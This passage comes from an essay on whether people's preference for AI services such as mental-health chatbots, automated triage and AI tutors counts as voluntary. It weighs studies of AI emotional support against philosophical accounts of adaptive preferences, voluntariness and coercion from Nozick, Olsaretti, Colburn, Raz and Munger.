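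Accuracy also had a large effect on people's choices in other experiments. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a December 2024 survey of 3,000 American adults led by the political scientist Ana Bracic. Respondents were up to 32.5 per cent more likely to choose a visit if the AI performed at or above the level of specialists, and a clinician's presence raised the likelihood by 18.4 per cent. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports an earlier American experiment in which 52.9 per cent chose a human doctor and 47.1 per cent an AI clinic. The odds of choosing AI rose by 48 per cent when the patient's doctor said that studies had proven it more accurate than specialists. They also rose by 25 per cent when the doctor said that she had long recommended the clinic to all her patients and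 that the nurse had confirmed appointments there. Since that second message contained no evidence that the AI was any good, a clinic can make patients somewhat more likely to prefer AI just by changing how it presents the options.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of this kind, which covered 30 uses of AI in health care. How well the technology worked was the most important feature in 17 of them. But all 27 studies relied on hypothetical choices, and none checked whether people later did what they had said they would. A respondent who picks "a psychotherapist, free, within an hour" is probably imagining a good one. Picking one takes no effort, and she does not have to confide in anyone to do it. The answers may therefore exaggerate how many people would leave AI for a better human service.

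Experiments on tutoring would mostly have to survey parents or schools, since pupils seldom make the choice. Even if adults were clearly willing to replace a teacher with a cheaper program, that would show nothing about what a pupil would pick.

### When people expect bias or judgment

A human service can also be bad because the person providing it is unfair. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine that they had applied for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager would assess them and one where an AI program would. Participants thought the AI was more impartial, yet 76.7 per cent chose the manager. They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

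In a second experiment, with 369 people, Claudy and colleagues varied what participants knew about the human. The decisions concerned hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the human was biased in the participant's favour, 63 per cent chose the human, compared with 19 per cent when the bias went against the participant. When participants knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63 per cent chose the AI. None of these decisions was medical, and participants only read about the bias. But the experiment kept the AI the same and made only the human option better or worse, which is not possible with usage data. People who expected prejudice preferred AI mostly because they wanted to avoid that prejudice.

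Medicine seems to follow a similar pattern. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, based on a survey published in 2023, reports that Americans strongly prefer human professionals to make medical decisions, although they think humans are more likely than AI to make culturally biased ones. Medical Economics (2024) described research by Rebecca Wang and others at Lehigh University and Seattle University in which patients who had been thinking about human bias saw AI as offering more fairness and integrity. A patient who has experienced prejudice is already aware of that bias. For her, a better human option means a fair doctor, and a shorter wait for the same doctor will not change her mind.

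Fear of judgment is harder for a clinic to remove, because it can persist when the therapist is kind. *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment* covers interviews with a few patients who had social anxiety disorder and had used an AI assistant. They valued that nobody could see them using it, and one had not told friends about it. A therapist cannot offer the same privacy, because therapy involves another person. But these patients also kept comparing the assistant with a human and felt that something was missing. One described the AI as "cast in a mold". Someone can want both the privacy of a machine and a relationship with a therapist, and her choice may depend on which she misses more that day.

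*Disclosure is not destigmatization*, a 2026 article, points out that people may tell a machine about their distress more readily while still hiding it from everyone else. In that case, the AI has made their shame easier to live with but hasn't addressed its causes. If stigma declined, a human therapist would become a better option for these people even if the therapist didn't change.

### Giving people the option they did not choose

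Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, because they gave some participants the kind of help they had turned down. They recruited 1,951 people for three experiments. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, rated how they expected to find sharing it with an AI and with a human stranger, and said which they would prefer to talk to. In the first experiment 75.5 per cent preferred AI, compared with 69.6 per cent in the second and 63.2 per cent in the third.

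People who chose AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger (by almost two points on a seven-point scale) and nearly as supportive. People who chose a human expected AI and humans to be equally non-judgmental, but humans to be much more supportive. The two groups apparently disagreed about what they would get, so the same improvement in human help would not appeal equally to both.

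In the second and third experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people, regardless of their choice, to five minutes of text chat with either an AI or another participant. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both the AI and the human listener had instructions to be supportive and empathetic, and participants knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person. After exclusions, the analysis covered 944 people, 429 of whom had not received the partner they wanted.

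Among participants who had chosen AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy and by more than a point for enjoyment, satisfaction and the wish to continue. Among those who had chosen a human, the AI's ratings were about half a point higher for satisfaction, but not significantly higher for empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. People who had wanted a human got less out of the AI's messages, even though Shi and colleagues, who used a language model to score the messages for empathy, found no difference between those sent to the two groups.

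Satisfaction scores from people who chose an AI do not predict how it will feel to someone who wanted a human. That person might be a patient whose clinic admits him only through an automated triage system, or a pupil whose school has replaced the teacher with a program. Volunteers' high scores are therefore poor evidence that a deployer should require either of them to use the system.

The experiment also changed what people wanted. After the chat, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose for their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had originally chosen AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences or choices affect later ones.

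The paper stresses the appeal of AI, but its counts suggest that the human's appeal was stronger. Of the people assigned to AI, 67.7 per cent had chosen it before the chat, and that share rose by only about two points afterwards. Of those assigned to a human, 62.2 per cent had chosen AI beforehand, and that share fell by about 17 points. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently and every group had a conversation. A likely reason for the shift is that participants found their human partner less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points. Many people who chose AI to avoid judgment had apparently overestimated how much they would face.

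The shift is more striking because the human help was mediocre. The listeners were other survey participants with no training, who typed about 15 words per turn while the AI produced about 57. People who had chosen a human received less emotional support than they had expected. A good therapist might have shifted more people's choices, but none was available in these experiments. Outside a laboratory, most people's alternative to AI is a friend, a relative or a professional, and Shi and colleagues accept that results might differ if participants could choose someone like that.

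Their fourth study shows how much depends on what "human" means. It asked a different sample about personal issues and let them tick several answers. "Human" included anyone, online or in person, and 82.1 per cent ticked it, while 25.4 per cent ticked a chatbot. The samples and questions differed too much for an exact comparison. But a deployer could quote the paper's experiments with strangers to argue that most people prefer AI for emotional matters, and a critic could quote its fourth study to argue the opposite.

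### A month of daily conversations

The fourth study, a collaboration with OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned them to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the beginning and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Nearly all of the change was in two of the three groups.

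| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The impersonal group is a comparison because its members used the same product just as regularly, but their preferences hardly changed. The groups started at different levels, but the increase in preference for AI remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for that. The fall in preference for humans was statistically clear only in the personal group.

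The more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end, and the odds almost doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation. When the AI expressed empathy more often, people were also less likely to choose a human. These links do not prove that validation caused the change, because people chose how much to confide. Someone already drawn to AI would probably have told it more problems and received more sympathy in return.

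The result is also limited because participants reported what they would choose, and nobody observed whether they later called a friend less often. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, because Shi and colleagues excluded those who skipped surveys or daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. People who found the conversations pointless had more reason to drop out, so the change in the whole group might have been smaller.

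If using AI makes people even modestly more likely to prefer it, that complicates the appeal to users' preferences. Suppose a health service gives everyone on its waiting list a chatbot, and a year later asks whether they prefer AI or a therapist. It would find more support for AI than it would have found before. If it then cites the survey as a reason to hire fewer therapists, it is citing a preference that its shortage of therapists helped to produce. Whether that makes the preference suspect depends on how it came about.

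### Adaptive preferences

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form or lower to fit poor options. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, people's preferences change without their noticing, as a way of easing the frustration of wanting what they cannot have, typically by making the unattainable thing seem worse. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which he thought compatible with autonomy. In the invented example, the woman would be adapting if, after a few months in the queue, the therapist's value to her fell from 10 to 4 and she came to think that therapy was overrated.

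The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have long been deprived may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a survey of their satisfaction makes their lives look better than they are. In a 1944 health survey he cited from Singur, near Calcutta, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, against 2.5 per cent of widows, though widows were among the most deprived people in India. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described women in a drought-stricken part of southern India who had no reliable clean water and did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until they learned about alternatives from a government programme. She concluded that what people are owed cannot depend only on what they say they want. On her view, a health service that owes someone adequate care still owes it to her if she has stopped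 expecting it.

Some of the evidence on AI fits these accounts. In *Understanding University Students’ Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps*, students knew that mental health services were overwhelmed and felt guilty about taking up clinicians' time. One liked AI because "You don’t feel like you’re sort of wasting a GP’s time." In a survey, this would count as a wish not to be a burden, which sounds like a personal trait, but part of the burden comes from the length of the queue. A student whose surgery had free appointments every afternoon would have less to feel guilty about. Scarcity has changed what the student quoted wants, though this is not quite the fox's mistake, because he has not decided that doctors are useless.

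But a critic who says that the woman on the waiting list only wants a chatbot because she has adapted to deprivation treats her as someone who doesn't know her own mind, when she may have compared her options correctly. The philosopher Uma Narayan made this objection to Western descriptions of women in restrictive communities, who often know exactly what they dislike about a custom and comply to get something they need. Serene Khader developed the point in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), arguing that many choices outsiders blame on adaptation are trade-offs between goods, which a person can make with her judgment and self-respect intact. Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preference for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would be likely to give up in better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders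 should treat the preference as a reason to talk to the person about what she wants, not as permission to overrule her.

In the invented example, the woman ranks the chatbot (5) above waiting without help (3). That ranking is sensible whether or not her opinion of therapists has changed, so it doesn't need to be explained as an adaptive preference. Adaptation is a concern for her rating of the therapist she was never offered. If a deployer claims only that she prefers the chatbot to nothing, calling her preference adaptive insults her needlessly. But if it claims that she prefers AI to therapists and that the clinic can therefore stop recruiting them, it is relying on a rating that scarcity may have changed, and it isn't disrespectful to ask how she came to that rating. Whether a choice between 5 and 3 is voluntary is a separate question, which would arise even if her opinion of therapists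 had never changed.

### Telling adaptation from learning

People can also come to like AI because they have found that it is good. A man who expected canned phrases and got useful questions has learned something about AI, and a critic would be wrong to attribute his new opinion to scarcity. Shi and colleagues found signs of this. After five minutes with an AI, people who had originally chosen a human rated the AI's emotional support as high as people who had chosen AI had expected it to be. The experiment gave them a partner at once, so they changed their minds because they had used the AI, not because they had adapted to a shortage.

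Adaptation and learning should affect people's opinions of human help differently. Someone who learns that AI is good will think better of it but has no reason to think less of therapists, while someone who adapts to scarcity may decide that therapists are not worth having, even if her opinion of AI stays the same. In the experiments with strangers, Shi and colleagues asked participants after the chat to rate only the partner they had talked to, so the ratings cannot show whether talking to an AI also made humans seem worse. In the month-long study, participants' preference for humans fell although they had not lost access to anyone. Neither scarcity nor new information about humans easily explains the drop. Participants may have concluded that AI suited some conversations better, or grown used to a listener who always agrees.

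People who have tried both kinds of help can compare them better than people who have tried only one, and most users of the app Ash who compared it with their past therapy rated the app more helpful. But Stamatis and colleagues also report a finding that doesn't fit the learning explanation well. Among these users, those who mentioned trouble getting access to therapy rated Ash more favourably against their past therapist, by about half a point on a five-point scale. How hard it is to get an appointment should not affect how good the appointments were, so this looks a little like sour grapes. There is also an innocent explanation, since the researchers counted difficulty finding a suitable therapist as an access problem, and people who had a poor match had good reason to prefer the app.

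In *Where Can Artificial Intelligence Assist Cancer Care?*, cancer patients in China who waited longer in a digital waiting room and were less satisfied with their care had a stronger intention to use AI. They may have adapted to bad service or made a sensible plan to avoid it. We can't tell which from a single survey, because it measures opinions only after they have formed.

Elster offered a test for telling adaptive preferences from learned ones. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the lost option returns, whereas someone who has learned something doesn't unlearn it because her options improve. Applied to AI, the test is whether people switch back when a good human service becomes available again. A health service could run it on its own waiting list by giving a random half of the patients a chatbot, leaving the other half to the ordinary wait, and offering everyone a prompt appointment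 with a good therapist after six months. For comparison, it would make the same offer to some patients on the day they were referred.

If nearly everyone took the appointment in all three groups, the chatbot was a stopgap. If the two groups that had waited declined equally often, and more often than the patients who had not waited, then either the wait itself lowered what people wanted or some had recovered on their own, which the researchers would need to check. If only the chatbot group declined more often, using the chatbot would be the likely cause. The service would then have to find out whether the patients who declined had learned something true from using it, by comparing how well they were doing with how well similar patients did in therapy. A patient who turns down a therapist because a chatbot has helped her has learned something true, but one who does so because the chatbot is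 pleasant, while her depression gets worse, has formed a preference that the product encouraged and that she might disown if she saw the comparison.

The reversal test works less well for someone who never had the better option. A pupil who has had only an AI tutor for mathematics has not lowered his opinion of good mathematics teachers, because he has never had one. If he says he prefers the AI, even in his first week with a new teacher, he may only be reporting what he is used to. His preference would become informative after a term or two with both, but a school that cannot hire a mathematics teacher cannot give him that experience.

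## Does having no good alternative make a choice involuntary?

The woman on the waiting list uses the chatbot because six months without help would be worse. Nobody has threatened her, and she has ranked her options sensibly. But if taking the better of two poor options is not voluntary, and only voluntary consent is valid, then her acceptance is not valid consent. The better-than-nothing argument would then fail for people with no good alternative, the group it relies on most.

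Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using examples about work, such as a labourer who takes a dangerous job because the alternative is hunger. They disagree about what must be wrong with a person's options for her choice to be involuntary, and about whether her reasons for choosing also matter.

### Who limited the options, and by what right

The account most favourable to deployers is the libertarian one in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On this account, poor options make a choice involuntary only if other people limited those options and had no right to act as they did. Someone who would rather fly unaided but has to walk still walks voluntarily, because nature set the limit.

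Nozick imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable woman and man marry each other, then the next two, and so on. The last two can marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the 25 people already taken. Nozick thought they would still marry voluntarily, because everyone before them merely exercised a right to choose. Similarly, he thought a worker who must work or starve chooses his job voluntarily if everybody else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

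By the same reasoning, if the waiting list grew because therapists left for private practice, as they had every right to do, the woman would be accepting the chatbot voluntarily, however long the wait.

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick's definition makes freedom depend on a prior theory of rights. Suppose a court justly imprisons a criminal. Nobody has violated his rights, so by Nozick's definition nobody is forcing him to stay in prison, which Cohen thought absurd. The definition also weakens the libertarian argument that voluntary dealings make market outcomes just. If "voluntary" only means that nobody violated anyone's rights, then calling the dealings voluntary adds nothing to the claim that the market respects rights, which critics of libertarianism dispute.

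Suppose two women each wait six months for treatment and turn to a chatbot. One has paid an insurer for prompt therapy, and the insurer has broken the contract. The other depends on a public health service that the law requires to treat her. Nozick thought people have rights against wrongs such as force and fraud, plus any rights they acquire through dealings such as contracts. On his account, the first woman acts involuntarily and the second probably does not. Someone who believes in a right to health care could use the same definition and conclude that both act involuntarily. Yet the two women may be equally desperate and equally reluctant, and no fact about either would settle the disagreement.

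### Whether any alternative was acceptable

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes freedom, which concerns what a person could do without anyone or anything preventing her, from voluntariness, which concerns why she does what she does. Colburn (2008) recounts her two examples in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily because the journey would kill her. Wendy lives in a city with an impenetrable fence around it. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there.

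Olsaretti (2004), in *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, holds that a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Hirose, in a review of the book, explains how this bears on the libertarian argument that a starving worker acts voluntarily because an employer who acts within his rights does not make the worker unfree. Olsaretti rejects the inference from freedom to voluntariness, because the worker can be as free as Daisy and have as little real choice.

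Olsaretti judges acceptability by an objective standard, which she tentatively ties to well-being. If the standard were subjective, as Colburn points out, a party guest who considers champagne the only acceptable drink would be drinking it non-voluntarily. Olsaretti does not give a complete account of the standard, but going without food, water or shelter clearly falls below it. Widerquist (2008), in *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade*, similarly uses theories of human need to decide when people have a reasonable way to avoid dealing with others.

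The line between acceptable and unacceptable alternatives matters a great deal for AI services. Six months of untreated severe depression is surely unacceptable by any standard of well-being. Six months of mild exam nerves probably is not, so a student who uses a chatbot during that wait would be choosing voluntarily even if he disliked it. On this account, then, not every AI service that benefits from a waiting list is objectionable.

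### Two patients with the same options

On Olsaretti's definition, a choice made without an acceptable alternative is non-voluntary only if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. The woman in the previous section would leave the chatbot for a therapist, while the man would keep it. She uses the chatbot because she cannot face the wait, and he uses it because he likes it. If the wait is objectively unacceptable for both, Olsaretti's account makes her choice non-voluntary and his voluntary, although they had the same options and chose the same one.

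This fits common sense better than a rule that looks only at the options. It would be odd to tell the man that he has no real choice when he is doing what he would do anyway. But it also means that we can't tell from usage records whose choice is voluntary, because they don't record why people came. Of the people surveyed, those who named access to professional care as their main reason are the most likely to have chosen non-voluntarily in this sense.

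Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, finds two readings of "because" in Olsaretti's book and argues that neither works. On the first, people choose an option voluntarily when they find it very attractive. That seems too demanding, since people often choose things they find merely good enough. On the second, which Olsaretti proposes for mixed motives, people choose voluntarily if they would have chosen the same option even with an acceptable alternative. Hyams asks which alternative this test refers to. The man on the waiting list would keep his chatbot rather than see a therapist like the one who belittled him, but he might leave it for a kind therapist. If the test covered every imaginable alternative, no choice would be voluntary, because people can always imagine something better.

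One could repair the test by comparing the chatbot with a barely acceptable service, such as a competent therapist available within a few weeks. The test would then give an answer for each patient, provided people can agree on what is acceptable.

### What people believe about their options

Colburn accepts the core of Olsaretti's account but makes two criticisms, one of which concerns beliefs. A robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, who opens the safe to save her life, not knowing that the gun is empty. Later he threatens another manager, Grace, who has heard about Hilda and assumes that the gun is empty again. She opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, but this time the gun is loaded. Hilda acted non-voluntarily even though she had an acceptable alternative, while Grace acted voluntarily without one. Voluntariness therefore depends on the options a person believes she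 has, and Colburn concludes that people need good information about their options as well as good options.

In *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, Olsaretti (2008) calls this point "entirely well-taken", though she asks whether all kinds of beliefs should count. A person in crisis may use a chatbot because she does not know that human volunteers answer texts all night. Her choice is then non-voluntary even though an acceptable alternative exists. The deployer could fix that by telling her about the volunteers, which nearly all deployers can do, even though many cannot shorten a queue.

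Colburn's other criticism concerns morality. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond might jump in because no other course is acceptable. Olsaretti's definition seems to make the rescue non-voluntary, so the rescuer would deserve no praise for it. To avoid this, Colburn counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser, or someone whose well-being she treats as her own, and the harm is more than anyone could reasonably expect her to bear. Olsaretti finds this less convincing and argues that the moral character of options should sometimes affect voluntariness too.

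The hard case for Colburn is Carlos, who works with dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. If he could also grow coca for the drug trade in safe conditions, but refused on principle, he would still seem to have no real choice about the pesticides. Colburn accepts that Carlos would then be acting voluntarily, since otherwise nobody could praise him for refusing to grow coca. Colburn adds that there may be other reasons to improve Carlos's working conditions.

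The disagreement matters for patients who feel they should leave scarce appointments to others, like the students who felt guilty about taking up clinicians' time. Suppose a patient could see a therapist but uses a chatbot because she believes it would be wrong to take the place of someone sicker. On Colburn's view, she chooses the chatbot voluntarily. Olsaretti's view leaves room to say that the shortage forced her, which seems closer to the truth, because patients' decency doesn't show that the service has given them enough options. Colburn would reach a different conclusion about the survey participant who feared that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after her husband, because she was avoiding serious harm to someone whose well-being she presumably treated as her own.

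### Life-saving surgery

A patient with a ruptured appendix agrees to an operation because she will die without it. Her consent is plainly valid, but on Olsaretti's account her choice is non-voluntary, because she makes it for lack of an acceptable alternative. If valid consent had to be voluntary in this sense, the surgeon would have no permission and the operation would be an assault. Any argument that voids the consent of the woman on the waiting list merely because she has no acceptable alternative would void this patient's consent as well.

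Nozick's account gives the right answer here, since nature limited her options. But it would also make her choice voluntary if the surgeon demanded her house as payment, provided he had the right to refuse to operate.

Some writers do apply something like Olsaretti's test to consent. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* considers trials that supply heroin to people who find buying it on the street unbearable and abstinence impossible. It argues that their consent could be non-voluntary, because they may believe that joining the trial is their only option. The argument is hypothetical, with no evidence about how such people decide, and it concludes only that researchers should not take voluntariness for granted. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* argues the opposite, that desperation and a lack of alternatives do not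 prevent valid consent. It holds that circumstances cannot wrong anybody, since only agents have duties to breach.

One could save Olsaretti's account by saying that it concerns responsibility and not permission. She designed it to explain when people should bear the consequences of their own choices, which philosophers call substantive responsibility. On this reading, the surgical patient gives the surgeon valid permission, but if she is left with a disability, nobody can refuse to help her on the ground that she chose the operation. Likewise, the woman on the waiting list permits the deployer to supply a chatbot and process her messages, but if its bad advice worsens her depression, the deployer cannot reply that she accepted the risk. This is a substantial limit, since deployers who point to users' choices usually want both permission and release from blame.

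Hyams doubts that the account can explain even this much. Olsaretti acknowledges that her judgments about responsibility guided her judgments about voluntariness, so the account may only restate what she already thought about responsibility. Her argument against libertarians also needs the account to do more than allocate burdens, because libertarians treat voluntariness as a condition for binding people to their agreements. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, argues that libertarians who adopted Olsaretti's account would have to stop enforcing any contract that someone made because they had no acceptable alternative. Very poor people would then struggle to borrow or trade at all.

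Bornschein distinguishes a worker who can resign at any time from one who has signed up for years. The first has not bound himself by taking a bad job, so his lack of alternatives matters less. Similarly, a chatbot user who can delete the app tonight has given permission she can withdraw. If she has also committed to a year's subscription or given up her right to sue, she has bound herself, and it is harder to hold her to that if she agreed out of desperation.

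Another answer is that valid consent needs less than full voluntariness, but this may not separate the surgical patient from the bank manager with a gun at her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as "sufficiently capacitated, informed, and voluntary", so the patient's consent could be voluntary enough. The bank manager, though, has about as much choice as the patient, and her agreement gives the robber no permission. In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, de Jasay quotes Olsaretti as holding that coerced choices and other limited choices are non-voluntary for exactly the same reason. If that is right, either both agreements would meet a lower standard of voluntariness or neither would.

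The two cases differ in how the other party obtained the agreement. The surgeon found the patient ill and offered to help, while the robber created the danger in order to get the money. In *Voluntary Consent*, Kiener builds a theory on this idea, in which consent is voluntary if the process of obtaining it meets principles of justification between the two people. On this view, the surgical patient's consent can be voluntary, but a surgeon who hid another treatment from her can still be at fault. The LSU Law Center similarly notes that in American medical law, even in an emergency, voluntariness can become an issue if a physician pressures a patient into one treatment when acceptable alternatives exist.

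As with surgery, a lack of acceptable alternatives to an AI service does not by itself invalidate consent, but it makes the conduct of whoever asks for that consent matter more.

### Options over a whole life

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person, one who is partly the author of her own life, needs an adequate range of options as well as mental ability and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and can only decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her so relentlessly that she can think only of escape. Both make choices all day, but neither is autonomous, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all about survival.

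Raz's requirement of adequate options applies to a life as a whole, not to each decision. The surgical patient had one option that afternoon, but she can still be autonomous if she had plenty of others before and has plenty after. So the requirement doesn't threaten her consent. It does support a complaint against anyone with a duty to provide adequate options, and Raz thought governments should help secure them.

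### How each side would fare without the deal

The political economist Michael Munger coined the word "euvoluntary", from a Greek prefix meaning "well" or "truly", for exchanges that are voluntary in a fuller sense. *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) lists six conditions. The first five are that the parties own what they exchange, can transfer it, are not subject to fraud or compulsions such as addiction, do not impose large costs on others, and are not acting under threat. An exchange that meets these five is voluntary in the ordinary sense. To be euvoluntary, it must also meet the sixth, that dire necessity does not drive either party to the deal and neither has enough bargaining power to impose an abusive price.

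Bargaining power here means the ability to harm someone by refusing to deal. It depends on how badly each side would fare without an agreement. A chatbot company loses almost nothing when one user leaves, but a severely depressed user may lose her only support, so the exchange is not euvoluntary.

An exchange can still be just when one side has no good alternative. In *Euvoluntary or Not, Exchange Is Just*, Munger (2011) argued that the law should generally permit such exchanges, because they may be the only way for desperate people to improve their position. This is close to the better-than-nothing argument. In a later paper, Guzmán and Munger are more cautious. They hold that exchanges in competitive markets are just even when one side is desperate, but that a single seller facing a desperate buyer can act unjustly.

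Guzmán and Munger take the idea from *Venditio*, a short text John Locke wrote in 1695. In one of its examples, a ship that has lost its anchors meets another with one to spare. Locke thought the seller should charge what he would charge a buyer who was not in distress. Guzmán and Munger call this imagined bargain a "fictitious negotiation". They soften Locke's rule, suggesting that there may be many just prices and that the highest falls as the buyer grows more desperate.

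The test could extend to terms other than price. A deployer could ask whether someone who could see a good therapist next week would accept the same use of her transcripts. If she would refuse, the deployer is getting those terms only because its actual users have no good alternative. The claim about competition is harder to accept. Guzmán and Munger read Locke as holding that even starvation wages would be just if the labour market was competitive. Ten competing chatbot companies that all sold their users' secrets would meet the same standard, although their users would be no better protected than if there were only one company.

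### The three cases

| Account | Adult on the waiting list | Patient with automated triage | Parents of the pupil with an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Voluntary, unless someone broke a promise of therapy | Voluntary, unless the clinic had promised him staff | Probably not voluntary, because the law compels attendance |
| Olsaretti | Non-voluntary if she uses it because the wait is unacceptable | Non-voluntary, unless he would use it anyway | Non-voluntary for those who agree because they have no acceptable alternative |
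| Raz | Consent can stand, but her options may be inadequate | Little effect on his autonomy | The child may lose important later options |
| Guzmán and Munger | Not euvoluntary if she is desperate, but just if apps compete | Not euvoluntary, and possibly unjust if he has no other clinic | Not euvoluntary for parents with nowhere else to go |

The accounts divide most sharply over the adult. Nozick would judge whether her choice is voluntary only by whether anyone violated her rights, while Olsaretti would consider how bad the wait is and why she opened the app. Colburn distinguishes a person's long-term plans from what she does now. He argues that a heavy drinker who refuses a drink acts voluntarily, since one more would probably not kill her. By the same reasoning, the woman may use the chatbot voluntarily on an ordinary evening that she could bear alone, but non-voluntarily on a night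 when she is suicidal.

If the clinic kept a telephone line and the triage patient knew about it, he would have an acceptable alternative, and using the automated system would be voluntary even if he complained. If the clinic hid the number, his choice would still be non-voluntary because he would believe he had no acceptable alternative. On Nozick's account, hiding the line would matter only if it violated the patient's rights, for instance through fraud.

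The pupil chooses nothing, so the accounts can apply only to his parents, if anyone asks them. Nozick's verdict follows from compulsory schooling, which goes beyond the minimal state he defended, and not from the missing teacher. For Olsaretti, parents agree voluntarily if they could afford a private tutor but like the program, but not if they agree only because their child would otherwise have no mathematics lessons. Both families would sign the same form, so the school could not tell from it which of them agreed voluntarily. Colburn's restriction makes no difference here, since parents usually treat their child's well-being as their own.

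## Can an offer that only adds an option be coercive?

Lacking a good alternative does not by itself invalidate consent, but coercion does. Coercion usually involves a threat, but several philosophers have argued that an offer can also coerce the person who accepts it, even when it takes nothing away from her. The chatbot doesn't seem to threaten the woman on the waiting list, because she can still wait six months without help, as she could before it existed, and she now has another option.

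### Threats, offers and baselines

Most of the modern discussion goes back to Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, one person coerces another by credibly announcing that he will make some action worse for her, so that she refrains from it at least partly for that reason. For example, a robber threatens to hurt you if you keep your wallet, so you hand it over.

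But an ordinary sale has the same form. The robber will hurt his victim if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. The travel agent will supply a holiday if the customer pays and none if she doesn't. We can tell a threat from an offer by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so refusing the robber leaves his victim below the baseline, and he has threatened her. People who pay nothing normally get no holiday, so refusing the travel agent leaves the customer at the baseline, and he has only made an offer.

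Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave owner beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner should not beat him at all. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

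Suppose the woman's health service, which the law requires to treat her, sends her a link to a chatbot. In the invented figures from earlier, a therapist next week was worth 10 to her, six months with the chatbot 5 and six months with nothing 3. If she ignores the link, she ends up at 3, as she would have without it, so on the predictive baseline the link is an offer worth 2 points. On the moral baseline she should have a therapist and be at 10, so she is 7 points short if she ignores the link and 5 short if she uses it. She prefers the moral baseline, so under Nozick's rule the link seems to count as a threat.

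The chatbot offer is not coercive in the way the slave's is. The slave can escape the beating by doing the task, but the woman can't get the therapist by using the chatbot. The service fails to provide the therapist whatever she does, so it is not withholding one as a penalty for refusing. It has broken its duty and, separately, offered her something. An insurer would be acting differently if it owed her therapy but would pay for it only after she had spent eight weeks with an app. She would then have to use the app to get something she was already owed, as the slave has to do the task to escape the beating.

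### Wertheimer's moralised test

In *Coercion* (1987), the American philosopher Alan Wertheimer used only the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer indicates that he will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice except to give in. For example, a threat to trample her flowers would not excuse her for giving in and killing someone.

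*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) illustrates the appeal of this test with two pharmacists. A customer urgently needs a medicine. One pharmacist, who runs a private business, sells it to him for a reasonable $50. The other works for the state, which requires her to dispense it free, but she demands a $50 kickback. The customer has equally little choice in both shops and pays the same amount, but he could fairly claim his money back on the ground of coercion only from the second pharmacist, because he had a right to get the medicine from her for free.

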